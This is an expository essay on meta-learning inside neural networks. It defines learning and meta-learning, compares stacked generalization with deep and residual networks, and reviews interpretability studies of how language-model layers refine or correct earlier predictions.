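# Meta-learning inside neural networks: whether hidden layers can learn from the outputs of other algorithms

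## Background: layers, learning and the two meanings of meta-learning

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of simple stages. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure called training fits to data. In the usual view, all the learning happens during training, and the finished network only applies the stored numbers. Meta-learning inside neural networks is the idea that parts of a network themselves learn, either from the outputs of other parts or from those of other algorithms.

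The idea that hidden layers can learn from the outputs of other algorithms has no agreed original statement. People make related claims about different systems, often in similar words, and evidence for one claim may not be evidence for another. Telling the claims apart requires a fairly exact understanding of what the parts of a network do and what counts as learning.

### The parts of a network and how training sets them

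Suppose a network receives a photograph and returns the probability that it shows a dog. The photograph arrives as a list of brightness values, x. The first stage, or layer, multiplies each value by a stored number, adds up the products, adds a constant, and then applies a simple bend, for instance by replacing any negative total with zero. It does this many times over with different stored numbers, so its output is again a list:

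$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

Here W and b are the stored numbers and f is the bend. The next layer does the same to h, and so on until the last layer returns the probability. Without the bend, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

The stored numbers are the network's weights, and the numbers in h are activations. The network computes new activations for each photograph using the same weights. A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output, and a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

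In *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) describe ordinary training as a search for the weights θ that minimise the loss L(D; θ, ω). D is a set of examples with known answers, and the loss is a number that grows with the network's errors on them. The symbol ω stands for the choices made before training about how the network learns, such as the search method. The trained network is then judged by its accuracy on further examples with known answers.

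The standard search method is gradient descent. For each weight, it computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently. It starts with the slope at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying slopes as it goes.

A network with two weights and no nonlinearity shows this. If the input is 2, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 3, the hidden activation is 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4, and the slope of the error at the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The slope for the second weight is −4 times the hidden activation, or −4. The slope for the first weight is −4 times the second weight times the input, or −24. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.74 and 3.04, the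 next forward pass returns about 4.5, and the squared error falls to about 0.25.

The slope for the second weight contains the first layer's output, and the slope for the first weight contains the second weight. So whenever backpropagation trains a network with several layers, the later layers learn from the outputs of earlier ones, and each layer affects how the others change. Since this follows from the arithmetic alone, a claim that layers learn from one another is worth arguing about only if it means something more.

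Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly transformers, which have a less uniform layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each block adds to this list, x, rather than replacing it, first with x ← x + attention(x) and then with x ← x + MLP(x), leaving aside some rescaling.

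The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It is a pair of plain layers with a bend between them. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the list at each position, fixed weights compute three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The current position's query, multiplied entry by entry with the key of position j and summed, gives a score for j. Attention then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and returns the average of the values in those shares:

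$$\text{attention} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of a key, and in a language model j runs over the current position and those before it. The weights never change during this computation, but the shares depend on the text, so the same network combines information differently for every input. Examples near the start of a text can therefore alter the prediction at its end. And since every block adds to the same running list, a later block is in a position to adjust what an earlier one contributed.

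### What counts as learning

The textbook definition, which Riddle (1998) gives in lecture notes on machine learning, is that a program learns if its measured performance on some class of tasks improves with experience. This works for judging a whole program but is too loose for looking inside one, because it doesn't specify what to look for. A more usable definition lists four features of a learning algorithm. It takes in examples, has some state that the examples can change, has an error signal or objective that sets the direction of the change, and afterwards does better on new cases from the same source.

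A lookup table stores every question with its answer and returns the answer when the question recurs. It takes in examples, has state and, at a stretch, has an objective, perfect recall, but it cannot answer a new question. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, calls building such a table trivial and therefore deals almost entirely with questions outside the known examples.

A fixed average is even further from learning. Take a rule that returns the mean of three weather forecasts. The mean may well be more accurate than each forecast, but the rule is no better on the thousandth day than on the first. A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging the temperatures it has recorded so far does learn, though weakly. The running average is its state, no other constant guess has a smaller squared error on the records, and in a steady climate the guess tends to improve as the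 records accumulate. Since an average can be used with or without learning, the fact that attention computes a weighted average doesn't settle whether it learns.

A thermostat has an error signal, the gap between the actual and chosen temperatures, and it acts to shrink that gap. But it doesn't learn, because it collects no examples and its rule never changes. It will respond to 17 degrees next winter exactly as it does today. A thermostat that recorded how long the house takes to warm up, and used those records to start the boiler earlier, would be learning.

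Linear regression has all four marks. Given the pairs (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3, 11), it adjusts two coefficients to minimize the squared error, which produces the line y = 3x + 2. For an input of 10, which has no entry in the lookup table, the line returns 32. That prediction is accurate only because the underlying relation is at least approximately linear, and every learner depends on some assumption of this kind.

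The four marks don't require the state to consist of weights. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) allows it to be either a network's weights or its memory, meaning activations that persist from one example to the next. He also formally defines learners that work within a network's input. Such a learner is a function that takes a set of examples and a new question and returns an answer, and it qualifies as a learning algorithm if its answers improve as the set of examples grows. This definition is looser than the four marks because it doesn't require an identifiable error signal. A network might satisfy it even if it is unclear whether anything inside the network resembles an error or an objective.

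### Learning from learners, and learning to learn

The term "meta-learning" has two meanings, one of which is learning from the outputs of other learners. *Toward Parallel and Distributed Learning by Meta-Learning*, a 1993 workshop paper by Chan and Stolfo, describes a way to handle datasets too large for one computer's memory. They split the data, trained a classifier on each part, and grouped the classifiers in pairs. For each pair they trained another classifier, called an arbiter, on examples that the pair handled badly, which in the simplest version were just those on which the two disagreed. When the two classifiers disagree on a new case, the arbiter breaks the tie. The arbiters were then paired and given arbiters of their own, and so on up to a single arbiter at the top. On a set of DNA sequences, a 64-way split left each classifier about 40 examples and reduced accuracy by about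 10% for most of the learning methods. Giving the arbiters twice as many training examples roughly halved this loss.

Chan and Stolfo said they were interested in the output of the learners, not in the learners themselves. Wolpert's stacking belongs to the same tradition. It trains a second-level model on other models' predictions for examples those models were not trained on. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev still call it meta-learning in *Stacking and Stability* (2019).

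In the other history, meta-learning means learning to learn. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, identifies his 1987 diploma thesis as his first publication on the subject, and Hospedales and colleagues also date the idea's first appearance to that year. The motivation is that, as Vilalta and Drissi point out, an ordinary learner produces the same hypothesis when it runs again on the same data, and it carries nothing over from one task to another. Learning to learn uses experience with many tasks to improve the learning procedure itself.

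In the notation above, ordinary training takes ω as given and searches for θ. Learning to learn searches for ω as well:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega \sum_i L^{meta}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, \omega,\, D_i^{val}\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta L^{task}\big(\theta,\, \omega,\, D_i^{train}\big)$$

The right-hand formula is the inner loop, which learns one task i. The left-hand formula is the outer loop, which adjusts ω so that what the inner loop learns works well on data held back from that task. Suppose each task is to recognise the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet from five samples of each letter, and ω is the set of starting weights. The inner loop trains from these weights on the five samples. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that the same brief training works better on other samples next time. The inner loop uses ω but cannot change it. The outer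 loop can also overfit, by finding an ω that suits the alphabets used in training but no others.

The inner loop can also work without a visible search. Hospedales and colleagues describe methods that train a function to map a whole dataset directly to a fitted model, so learning a new task takes one forward pass. The search happens beforehand, in the outer loop, when the function is trained.

Each sense excludes the other's central cases. Vanschoren (2018), in *Meta-Learning*, uses the term for learning from experience with other tasks, which building several models for one task does not in itself involve. Chan and Stolfo's arbiters are meta-learning by their own definition but would not qualify under Vanschoren's. Hospedales and colleagues call the usage inconsistent even within research on neural networks. Their own, narrower definition requires an explicit objective for the outer loop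 and end-to-end optimisation of the inner learner for that objective. On their account, a network that happens to learn its second task faster because of what it learned on its first is doing transfer learning.

### In-context learning

Large language models complicate that distinction. If a prompt, the text a user gives the model, contains a few worked examples of a task, the model often does better on the next case even though its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, in which training changes the weights. A prompt with one example is "one-shot" and a prompt with several is "few-shot". A "zero-shot" prompt has none and so, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes, involves no learning in the traditional sense.

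*When Context Sticks* (2026) traces the two-loop account of this ability to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on the language model GPT-3. In this account, training is the outer loop and adaptation to the prompt is the inner loop. The meta-learning is implicit, because GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token and no separate objective measured how well it learned from prompts. It may therefore not count as meta-learning by the stricter standard of Hospedales and colleagues. By contrast, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) present findings in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that suggest training on text can be understood as a kind of learning to learn.

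The scope of the term "in-context learning" is also unsettled. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues' definition applied to any language model, and later work narrowed it to transformers that predict the next token. *Nested Learning* itself returns to the broad usage and counts any adaptation to a given context. The definition that requires examples is easier to check against the four marks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression among the competing interpretations of what happens inside the model, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain with a single theory.

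### Four readings of the claim

With this in hand, the claim that hidden layers learn from the outputs of other algorithms divides into four.

In Reading 1, later layers learn during training to use and correct the predictions of earlier layers. For example, halfway through the dog network, the activations for a husky in snow might already favour "wolf". If Reading 1 is right, training has set the later weights so that a leaning towards "wolf" combined with a visible collar produces the answer "dog". To test this, a researcher could fit a small readout to the middle layer to find out what it predicts, then alter that prediction and leave the other activations alone. Reading 1 would gain support if the final answer shifted as a correction should, and if later layers trained on top of an earlier stage with different errors learned to make different corrections. If the middle layer held no recognisable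 prediction, or if scrambling the prediction made no difference, that would count against Reading 1, because the later layers would just be combining features such as fur and ears, as any layer does.

Reading 2 is that some layers, or earlier training, shape how other parts of the network learn. For example, a researcher might train a network on millions of photographs, freeze its lower layers, and train a new top layer on fifty X-rays. If the top layer needs fewer X-rays than it would above lower layers with random weights, the lower layers have affected its learning. The data, training procedure and starting accuracy must all match in this comparison, or a head start could be mistaken for faster learning. Finding no difference under matched conditions would count against Reading 2. A stronger form of the reading holds that some process selected the lower layers because other layers learn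 well on top of them. This requires an outer objective, or something with the same function, so faster learning alone can't establish it.

Reading 3 is that after training, within a single forward pass, layers run a learning algorithm on the outputs of earlier layers. For example, a network with frozen weights might receive a prompt containing the pairs (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3, 11), followed by the number 10, and return 32. On this reading, some of its layers have done something like fit a line to the pairs, with activations as the adjustable state. Errors that shrink as the number of pairs increases, on rules absent from training, would support this reading. Stronger evidence would be an internal quantity that matches the estimated slope and, when altered, changes the answer accordingly. It would be evidence against the reading if ten pairs helped no more than one, or if pairs with random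 answers helped as much as pairs with correct ones.

It is harder to say whether a network is learning when it only recognises which familiar task the prompt contains. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) study a setting in which the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a model with frozen weights can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in its input. They also conclude that this is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. Linear regression also only picks a member of a fixed family, the straight lines, yet it counts as learning by the four marks, so the result doesn't quite refute Reading 3. How far such a choice counts as learning depends on how large the family is and whether it extends beyond the tasks in training, so picking one of twenty memorised tasks is learning only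 in a weak sense.

In reading 4, a network acquires a skill, a trait or a learning procedure from the recorded outputs of an algorithm outside it. For example, a small network might train on the recorded moves of a chess program and come to play well without any of the program's search code. Kirsch's description of learning allows this, since the data can come from another automated system. The natural test is to train two identical networks, one on the outputs of a system that has the trait and one on the outputs of a system that lacks it. The reading has support if only the first network shows the trait, and shows it on cases outside the records. Those cases are needed because a network that can only replay recorded moves is a lookup table. If both networks show the trait, the records were not the cause.

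A network can satisfy some of these readings without satisfying others. The chess network can satisfy Reading 4 but fail Reading 3. If its input includes ten positions with good moves from a variant with altered rules, it may play an eleventh position no better than it would without them. Conversely, a network trained on thousands of small sets of physical measurements could learn to fit new measurements within a forward pass, which would satisfy Reading 3 but not Reading 4, because no other algorithm produced its training data. Reading 2 can also hold without Reading 1, since the frozen photograph layers may speed up learning on X-rays by supplying edges and textures, which are not predictions. But Reading 1 implies the weak form of Reading 2, because if later layers learn to correct earlier guesses, the source of those guesses has shaped what they learned. Reading 1 does not imply the strong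 form, because the earlier layers could have that effect without any process having chosen them for it.

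## Whether later layers learn from earlier layers' predictions

People already do what Reading 1 describes on purpose when they stack separate models. One model learns from the predictions of the others, and every step is explicit. Stacking is therefore a useful standard for judging whether later layers in a deep network treat the outputs of earlier layers in the same way.

### Stacked generalization

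Often several learning methods suit a dataset, and nobody knows which will do best on new cases. The usual solution was cross-validation, which meant hiding part of the data, training each method on the rest, scoring it on the hidden part, and keeping only the best one. Wolpert proposed keeping all the methods and training a second-level model to combine their predictions.

1. Set one example aside and train every first-level model on the other m − 1.
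2. Give each of these models the input of the missing example. Their predictions, together with the right answer, form one row of a new dataset.
3. Repeat this for every example, which gives m rows.
4. Train the second-level model on the rows, so that it learns to get from the predictions to the right answer.
5. Retrain the first-level models on all m examples. For a new case, collect their predictions and pass them to the second-level model, whose output is the final answer.

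Cross-validation is a special case in which the second-level model can only pick one column of predictions. Simple averaging is another, in which the second-level model doesn't use the rows at all. Wolpert calls both of these combiners "extraordinarily dumb". He argues that combining predictions is a learning problem like any other, so it should have an equally capable learner.

He tried this on a pronunciation task, where the input is a window of seven letters and the output is the sound of the middle one. Three first-level models each used only one letter, the third, fourth or fifth. Trained on 5,114 windows and tested on 2,189 others, they scored 23%, 69% and 25%. The stacked combination scored 88%, whereas cross-validation would have selected the 69% model.

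The gain is large partly because Wolpert gave each first-level model only one letter. Each guess therefore worked almost like a code for that letter, and the second-level model was in effect learning from three letters instead of one. It combined information more than it corrected mistakes. The same ambiguity comes up inside deep networks, where a later layer can use an earlier layer's output even if that output isn't a prediction in any interesting sense.

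Wolpert's version for a single model is closer to real correction, because the second-level model learns to estimate the first model's error from the position of the question and its distance to the nearest known example. The final answer is the first model's prediction minus half the estimated error. In 1,000 runs on random cubic curves, a model that joined the known points with straight lines had, on average, about 1.9 times the squared error of the corrected version.

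### Why the second level needs held-out predictions

The first three steps of the procedure require a lot of awkward retraining. A small case shows why it fails to train each first-level model once and use its predictions for the examples it has already seen, though this would take much less computation.

Suppose the right answers for four cases are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A smooth model predicts 2, 2, 3 and 3, whether or not those cases were in its training data. A memorizer returns the stored answer for any case it trained on, so it is perfect there, but on held-out cases it predicts 1, 4, 1 and 4. The second-level model has only one number to learn, the memorizer's share w in a weighted average:

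$$\text{prediction} = (1-w)\cdot\text{smooth} + w\cdot\text{memorizer}$$

On training predictions the memorizer contributes no error, so the total squared error is 2(1 − w)². This reaches zero at w = 1, and the second-level model discards the smooth model altogether. On held-out predictions the total is

$$2(1-w)^2 + 8w^2$$

which is smallest at w = 0.2.

| How the final prediction is made | Memorizer's share | Squared error on held-out cases |
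|---|---|---|
| Share fitted on training predictions | 1 | 8 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Smooth model alone | 0 | 2 |
| Share fitted on held-out predictions | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The memorizer has four times the error of the smooth model but still gets a fifth of the weight, because its errors fall on different cases. The error of 1.6 is a little too low, since the same four cases were used both to set w and to measure the error. Wolpert describes the mistake of fitting on training predictions as "generalizing how to learn". The rows then show only how well the first-level models reproduce their training data, not how well they predict other cases.

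Not every definition of stacking requires held-out predictions. Arsov and colleagues define it formally with a combiner fitted on predictions for the training set itself. Held-out predictions are still common in practice, though, as is the name "meta-learning". Mohammad (2026), in *CORE-STACK+*, fits combiners on held-out predictions from 14 image classifiers and calls the result meta-learning. In his tests on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, ordinary stacking reached 84.2% accuracy, against 83.9% for simple averaging and 83.1% for the best single model. These figures come from a single-author preprint. Mohammad argues that stacking is limited because models with similar designs or training data make nearly identical predictions, so small changes in the data cause large changes in the combining weights. Neighbouring layers of one network, which often differ by a small update, would presumably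 be an extreme case.

### Stacking inside a deep network

A deep network resembles a tall stack, in that later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones and training adjusts their weights to bring the final answer closer to the right one. But ordinary training lacks the step that the example above depends on. All layers train together on the same examples, so the later layers learn from the outputs of earlier layers already fitted to those examples. If the earlier layers have partly memorized the training set, the later weights adapt to inputs that are more informative than any they will get in use.

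Backpropagation also keeps changing the earlier layers to make their outputs more useful to the later layers, whereas Wolpert's first-level models don't change in response to the second-level model. The training objective doesn't reward an early layer for producing a right answer of its own, so the layer may never produce one.

Grubb and Bagnell (2013), in *Stacked Training for Overfitting Avoidance in Deep Networks*, added held-out predictions to networks that train one layer at a time. The networks labelled every part of a scene as car, building, sky and so on. Each layer took in image features along with the labels that the previous layer had predicted for a region and its neighbours. For every layer, Grubb and Bagnell trained extra copies, each with a different portion of the data left out, and used each copy's predictions on its left-out portion to train the next layer. They then discarded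 the copies. Accuracy rose from 80.49% to 81.86% on one dataset and from 83.53% to 84.94% on another. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly zeroes some of a layer's inputs during training, made almost no difference on the first dataset and slightly lowered accuracy on the second.

This is fairly direct evidence for Reading 1 in a network of this kind. The finished networks had the same design and trained on the same images. They differed in whether the later layers had learned from predictions with realistic errors or from predictions that looked better than they were. So what the later layers learned depended on the earlier layers' errors, and this changed the result by about 1.4 percentage points.

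Grubb and Bagnell's attempt with backpropagation went much worse. They kept ten copies of each layer, passed every example forward through the copies that hadn't trained on it, and computed the slopes with the main network. On three datasets for recognising digits or letters, this sometimes beat ordinary backpropagation but almost always lost to dropout. With three-layer networks, it did worse than no stacking. They attributed this to convergence problems and concluded that the method was a poor choice for fine-tuning deep networks.

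One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that labels have fixed meanings, unlike hidden activations. The label "sky" means the same thing whichever copy produces it, but two copies of a hidden layer can carry the same information in different positions. The next layer then receives inputs that don't match from one example to another. If that is right, stacking needs outputs that already count as predictions, which ordinary hidden layers don't supply.

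### Averaging is not correction

Many deep networks are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running list, as a transformer's blocks do. With two blocks, the result is

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

At each block, the signal can go through or skip past. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and with 50 blocks the average route passes through only 25 of them. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) used this to argue that the network resembles a large collection of shallow networks more than a single long chain of reasoning. Deleting one block destroys only half of the routes, so the damage should be limited. Language models do tolerate such deletions on some tasks. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) cite an experiment in which removing half of a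 model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but a larger effect on mathematics.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the view that a residual network works like a committee by trading depth for width. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version, also with the same number of weights, had an error rate of 7.37%, so depth still mattered. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble is dynamic and that this is why very deep residual networks are easy to train.

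The routes are unusual committee members. Half of them share the weights of f₂, and because f₂ is not linear, its output doesn't split neatly into one part for x and another for f₁(x). Training also fits the sum of the contributions to the right answer, rather than fitting each route separately. This matters for Reading 1 because it allows a block to compensate for other blocks without taking their outputs into account.

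Suppose two blocks contribute to a total that should be 5. During training, the first contributes 3, so gradient descent pushes the second towards 2. On a new case, the first block wrongly contributes 4. If the second always adds 2, the total is 6. If it responds to the first block's output, it can add 1 to make the total 5. The first block influenced what the second learned in both cases, but only the responsive block corrects a prediction. A network of blocks that always add 2 could be very accurate, but Reading 1 would be true of it at most in a trivial sense.

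Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three accounts of what layers in language models do. Layers might compose, building new features out of earlier ones, take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer, or make similar, noisy estimates whose errors partly cancel. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the middle layers turned the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. For the other 0.4%, typically the first tokens of documents, the middle layers changed it very little. In deeper models of the same family, each middle layer made a proportionally smaller change. This is evidence against composition, because extra layers that composed would be expected to add something new. Neighbouring updates also had little correlation with each other, which would be unlikely if the layers were following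 a smooth path.

Averaging makes a numerical prediction as well. If ℓ layers make independent errors of variance σ², the mean squared error of their average is σ²/ℓ, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should halve when the depth doubles. To check this, Liu and colleagues separated the loss into parts for width m, depth ℓ and amount of data D:

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}$$

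Here L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, A, B and C are constants, and the exponents a, b and c set how fast each part shrinks. Fitting the formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models that varied in size and training data, gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, compared with the exponent of 1 predicted by averaging.

An exponent near 1 doesn't by itself show that layers are averaging. Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks, with 6 to 48 blocks, to imitate a fixed network of 128 blocks. When the large network's blocks were unrelated to each other, the exponent was about 1. When they all shared the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to about 3 with enough training. An undertrained model taking smooth steps would therefore have much the same exponent as an averaging one, and Liu and colleagues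 say only that averaging is "probably" the explanation. Averaging also doesn't explain the first and last layers, which turn the residual stream by nearly a right angle in models of every depth. But it looks like the best current account of most of the layers in between, and it doesn't require those layers to correct one another.

### What a middle layer predicts

None of this rules out corrections at particular points in a network. Looking for them requires a way to turn a middle layer's activations into an answer.

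*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) derives a prediction for an image from each layer of a network. At each layer, the method finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which all the votes onward match the network's final answer. If the votes at layers one to six are wolf, wolf, dog, wolf, dog and dog, and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is five.

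Across four image datasets, predictions settled in earlier layers for clear, typical images than for confusing or mislabelled ones. Images with a low prediction depth also tended to be learned early in training, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83 for VGG16, a standard image network. The late layers therefore seem to handle the cases left over after the easy ones, which is roughly what we would expect under Reading 1.

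But the late layers don't always learn to handle those cases better. Baldock and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels. Partway through the network, votes often put the mislabelled images in their original, correct classes. In later layers, the votes moved to the false labels. Measured by the training loss, this is a successful correction, since the network is trained to produce the false label. It is also another case of the memorizer problem, because without held-out examples, training can't directly distinguish correcting an error from storing an exception.

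The same thing can happen with correctly labelled data. Baldock and colleagues picked the 100 CIFAR-10 images that most strongly combined settling late when held out of training with settling early when included. A vote at layer 4 classified 98% of these images correctly, while the full network classified only 25% correctly. This shows that a middle layer can contain a much better answer than the one the network gives. It doesn't show how often late layers spoil a good answer, because selecting images that settle late favours images whose early votes the network overturned.

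In a language model, researchers can borrow the readout from the network itself. After the last block, a transformer rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final stage to the list h_l that leaves an earlier layer l:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

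Suppose a residual stream has two entries, the score for "wolf" and the score for "dog". If we ignore the rescaling, entries of (2, 1) halfway through the network give "wolf" a probability of 73%. If a later block adds (−1, 2), the entries become (1, 3) and "dog" has a probability of 88%.

The logit lens can give misleading readouts of early layers, because these layers may store information in a different arrangement from the one the final matrix is trained to read. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It adjusts each layer's hidden state h_l to A_l h_l + b_l before applying the logit lens. Training leaves the network frozen and changes only A_l and b_l, to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

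In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open language models and described a pattern they call "Guess-then-Refine". In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final prediction. Roughly 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer, and nearly all the early predictions of rare tokens had.

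An early readout that differs from the final answer doesn't show that the network made a guess and then corrected it. A readout trained to match the final probabilities will tend to return the overall word frequencies when a layer contains little information, since that is the best available answer, so the apparent guess might come from the lens rather than the network. Gupta and colleagues tested part of this worry by training lenses that gave the most frequent token a thousandth of its usual influence, and that token still dominated the early layers. They take this as evidence that the bias towards common words lies in the layers. Even so, later layers might change the prediction without responding to it. In the two-entry example, the block might add (−1, 2) whether or not "wolf" was the top prediction.

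In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues took activations from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted them at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". So early in the network the model can still recover the right options from the question, while later it chooses among the options already in the residual stream. This is good evidence that later layers depend on candidates supplied by earlier ones. It doesn't meet the test for Reading 1, because the experiment replaced all the activations at that position and not just the predictions.

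### Refining an answer or computing something new

Csordás and colleagues come closer to the right test by skipping single layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B working on ten grade-school math problems. They measured how much skipping a layer changed each later layer's contribution to the residual stream. The later contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network but little when it was in the second half, even though the second-half layers mattered about as much for the final output.

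If a layer corrects the previous layer's prediction, its contribution should change when the previous layer is skipped. The late layers' contributions mostly didn't change, so each layer seems to shift the answer in a direction that doesn't depend much on the others. This fits the committee picture better than a chain of corrections. The late layers could still be responding to a prediction formed in the first half of the network, which skipping a single late layer wouldn't reveal.

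For much of the first half of the network, layers' contributions pointed against the existing residual stream, as one would expect from layers that erase information. Around the middle this reversed, and later contributions mostly reinforced what was already there. If the second half mainly overturned mistaken predictions, one would expect more erasing there. Csordás and colleagues caution that the measure is crude, since it can miss a new feature when the layer writing it also erases another.

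They also tested whether the model reuses anything the late layers compute. Skipping these layers at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect on predictions at later positions. Logit lens readings began to converge on the final answer at about the depth where these layers start. This suggests that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. But a few pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, had strong direct connections in which the later layer built on the earlier one's output.

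Larger models appear to spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of its 1.5-billion-parameter relative, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same division between early layers that combine features and late layers that make minor refinements. It concludes that extra depth mostly improves precision and that new capabilities come from extra width.

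Two studies appear to disagree about whether harder problems use more layers, but their results are compatible because they measured different things. Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence later computation, and found no sign that harder problems use more of them, either for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or for questions that require several facts in a row. Gupta and colleagues measured the layer at which an answer becomes readable. They found that words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For facts whose answer takes three tokens, the first token emerged at around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at 20 and the third at 12. A word can be readable at layer 5 while all the later layers go on adjusting its probability.

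The way current language models use their depth may not be inevitable either. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, a standard transformer trained this way scored 48%, against 41% for one that also had to predict the questions. So layers can learn to build on one another's intermediate results, but ordinary training on text may reward this only weakly.

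### Corrections that respond to a prediction

The best example of a real correction comes from one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Attention in a transformer runs as several heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes a head near the end of the model that lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text.

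In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components that tend to repeat recent words may favour "love" as the next word. The attention head's query at the last position encodes the current leading prediction, and its keys encode the words already in the text. When the two match strongly, the model is about to repeat a word, so the head lowers that word's score, which leaves "war" as the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues attribute about 77% of the head's effect to this mechanism.

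In copy suppression, a later head responds to an earlier component's prediction and adjusts when that prediction changes, rather than making a fixed contribution. Suppose a copying component adds 3 to the score for "love" and the suppressing head subtracts 2, for a net effect of 1. If a researcher deletes the copying component, the head has nothing to suppress, so the score falls by only 1, to 0. If the head always subtracted 2, the score would fall by 3, to −2.

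Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair, in which deleting a component does less damage than its contribution would suggest because later components compensate. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) showed that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another would often compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the explanation, though it would have given the models practice at coping with missing parts.

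Self-repair is weaker evidence for Reading 1 than it first appears. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found it across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting. Some of it also comes from rescaling rather than correction. Before the final readout, the model divides the residual stream by roughly its own length. A list of (3, 4) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 0.6. If a researcher deletes the component that supplied the 4, the length drops to 3 and the first entry becomes 1. The remaining contributions grow even though no layer did anything different. This effect still misleads anyone who edits a model by removing parts, but it doesn't show that later layers learned to fix earlier errors.

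Reading 1 therefore holds for some components and probably not for most layers. Copy suppression meets the first half of the test, because changing an earlier prediction changes the correction accordingly. The second half requires that later layers trained on top of different errors learn different corrections. Grubb and Bagnell's scene-labelling networks support this, but every layer in them outputs labels by design. The language-model experiments described here all used finished models and did not retrain the later layers above an altered earlier stage. Doing so seems quite feasible on a small transformer, and would provide more evidence about Reading 1 than further lens readings.

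### Whether learned correction is meta-learning

During training, the later layers clearly meet the four marks of learning, and the examples they learn from are the earlier layers' outputs. When those outputs are predictions, this is arguably meta-learning in the older sense of learning from the outputs of other learners.

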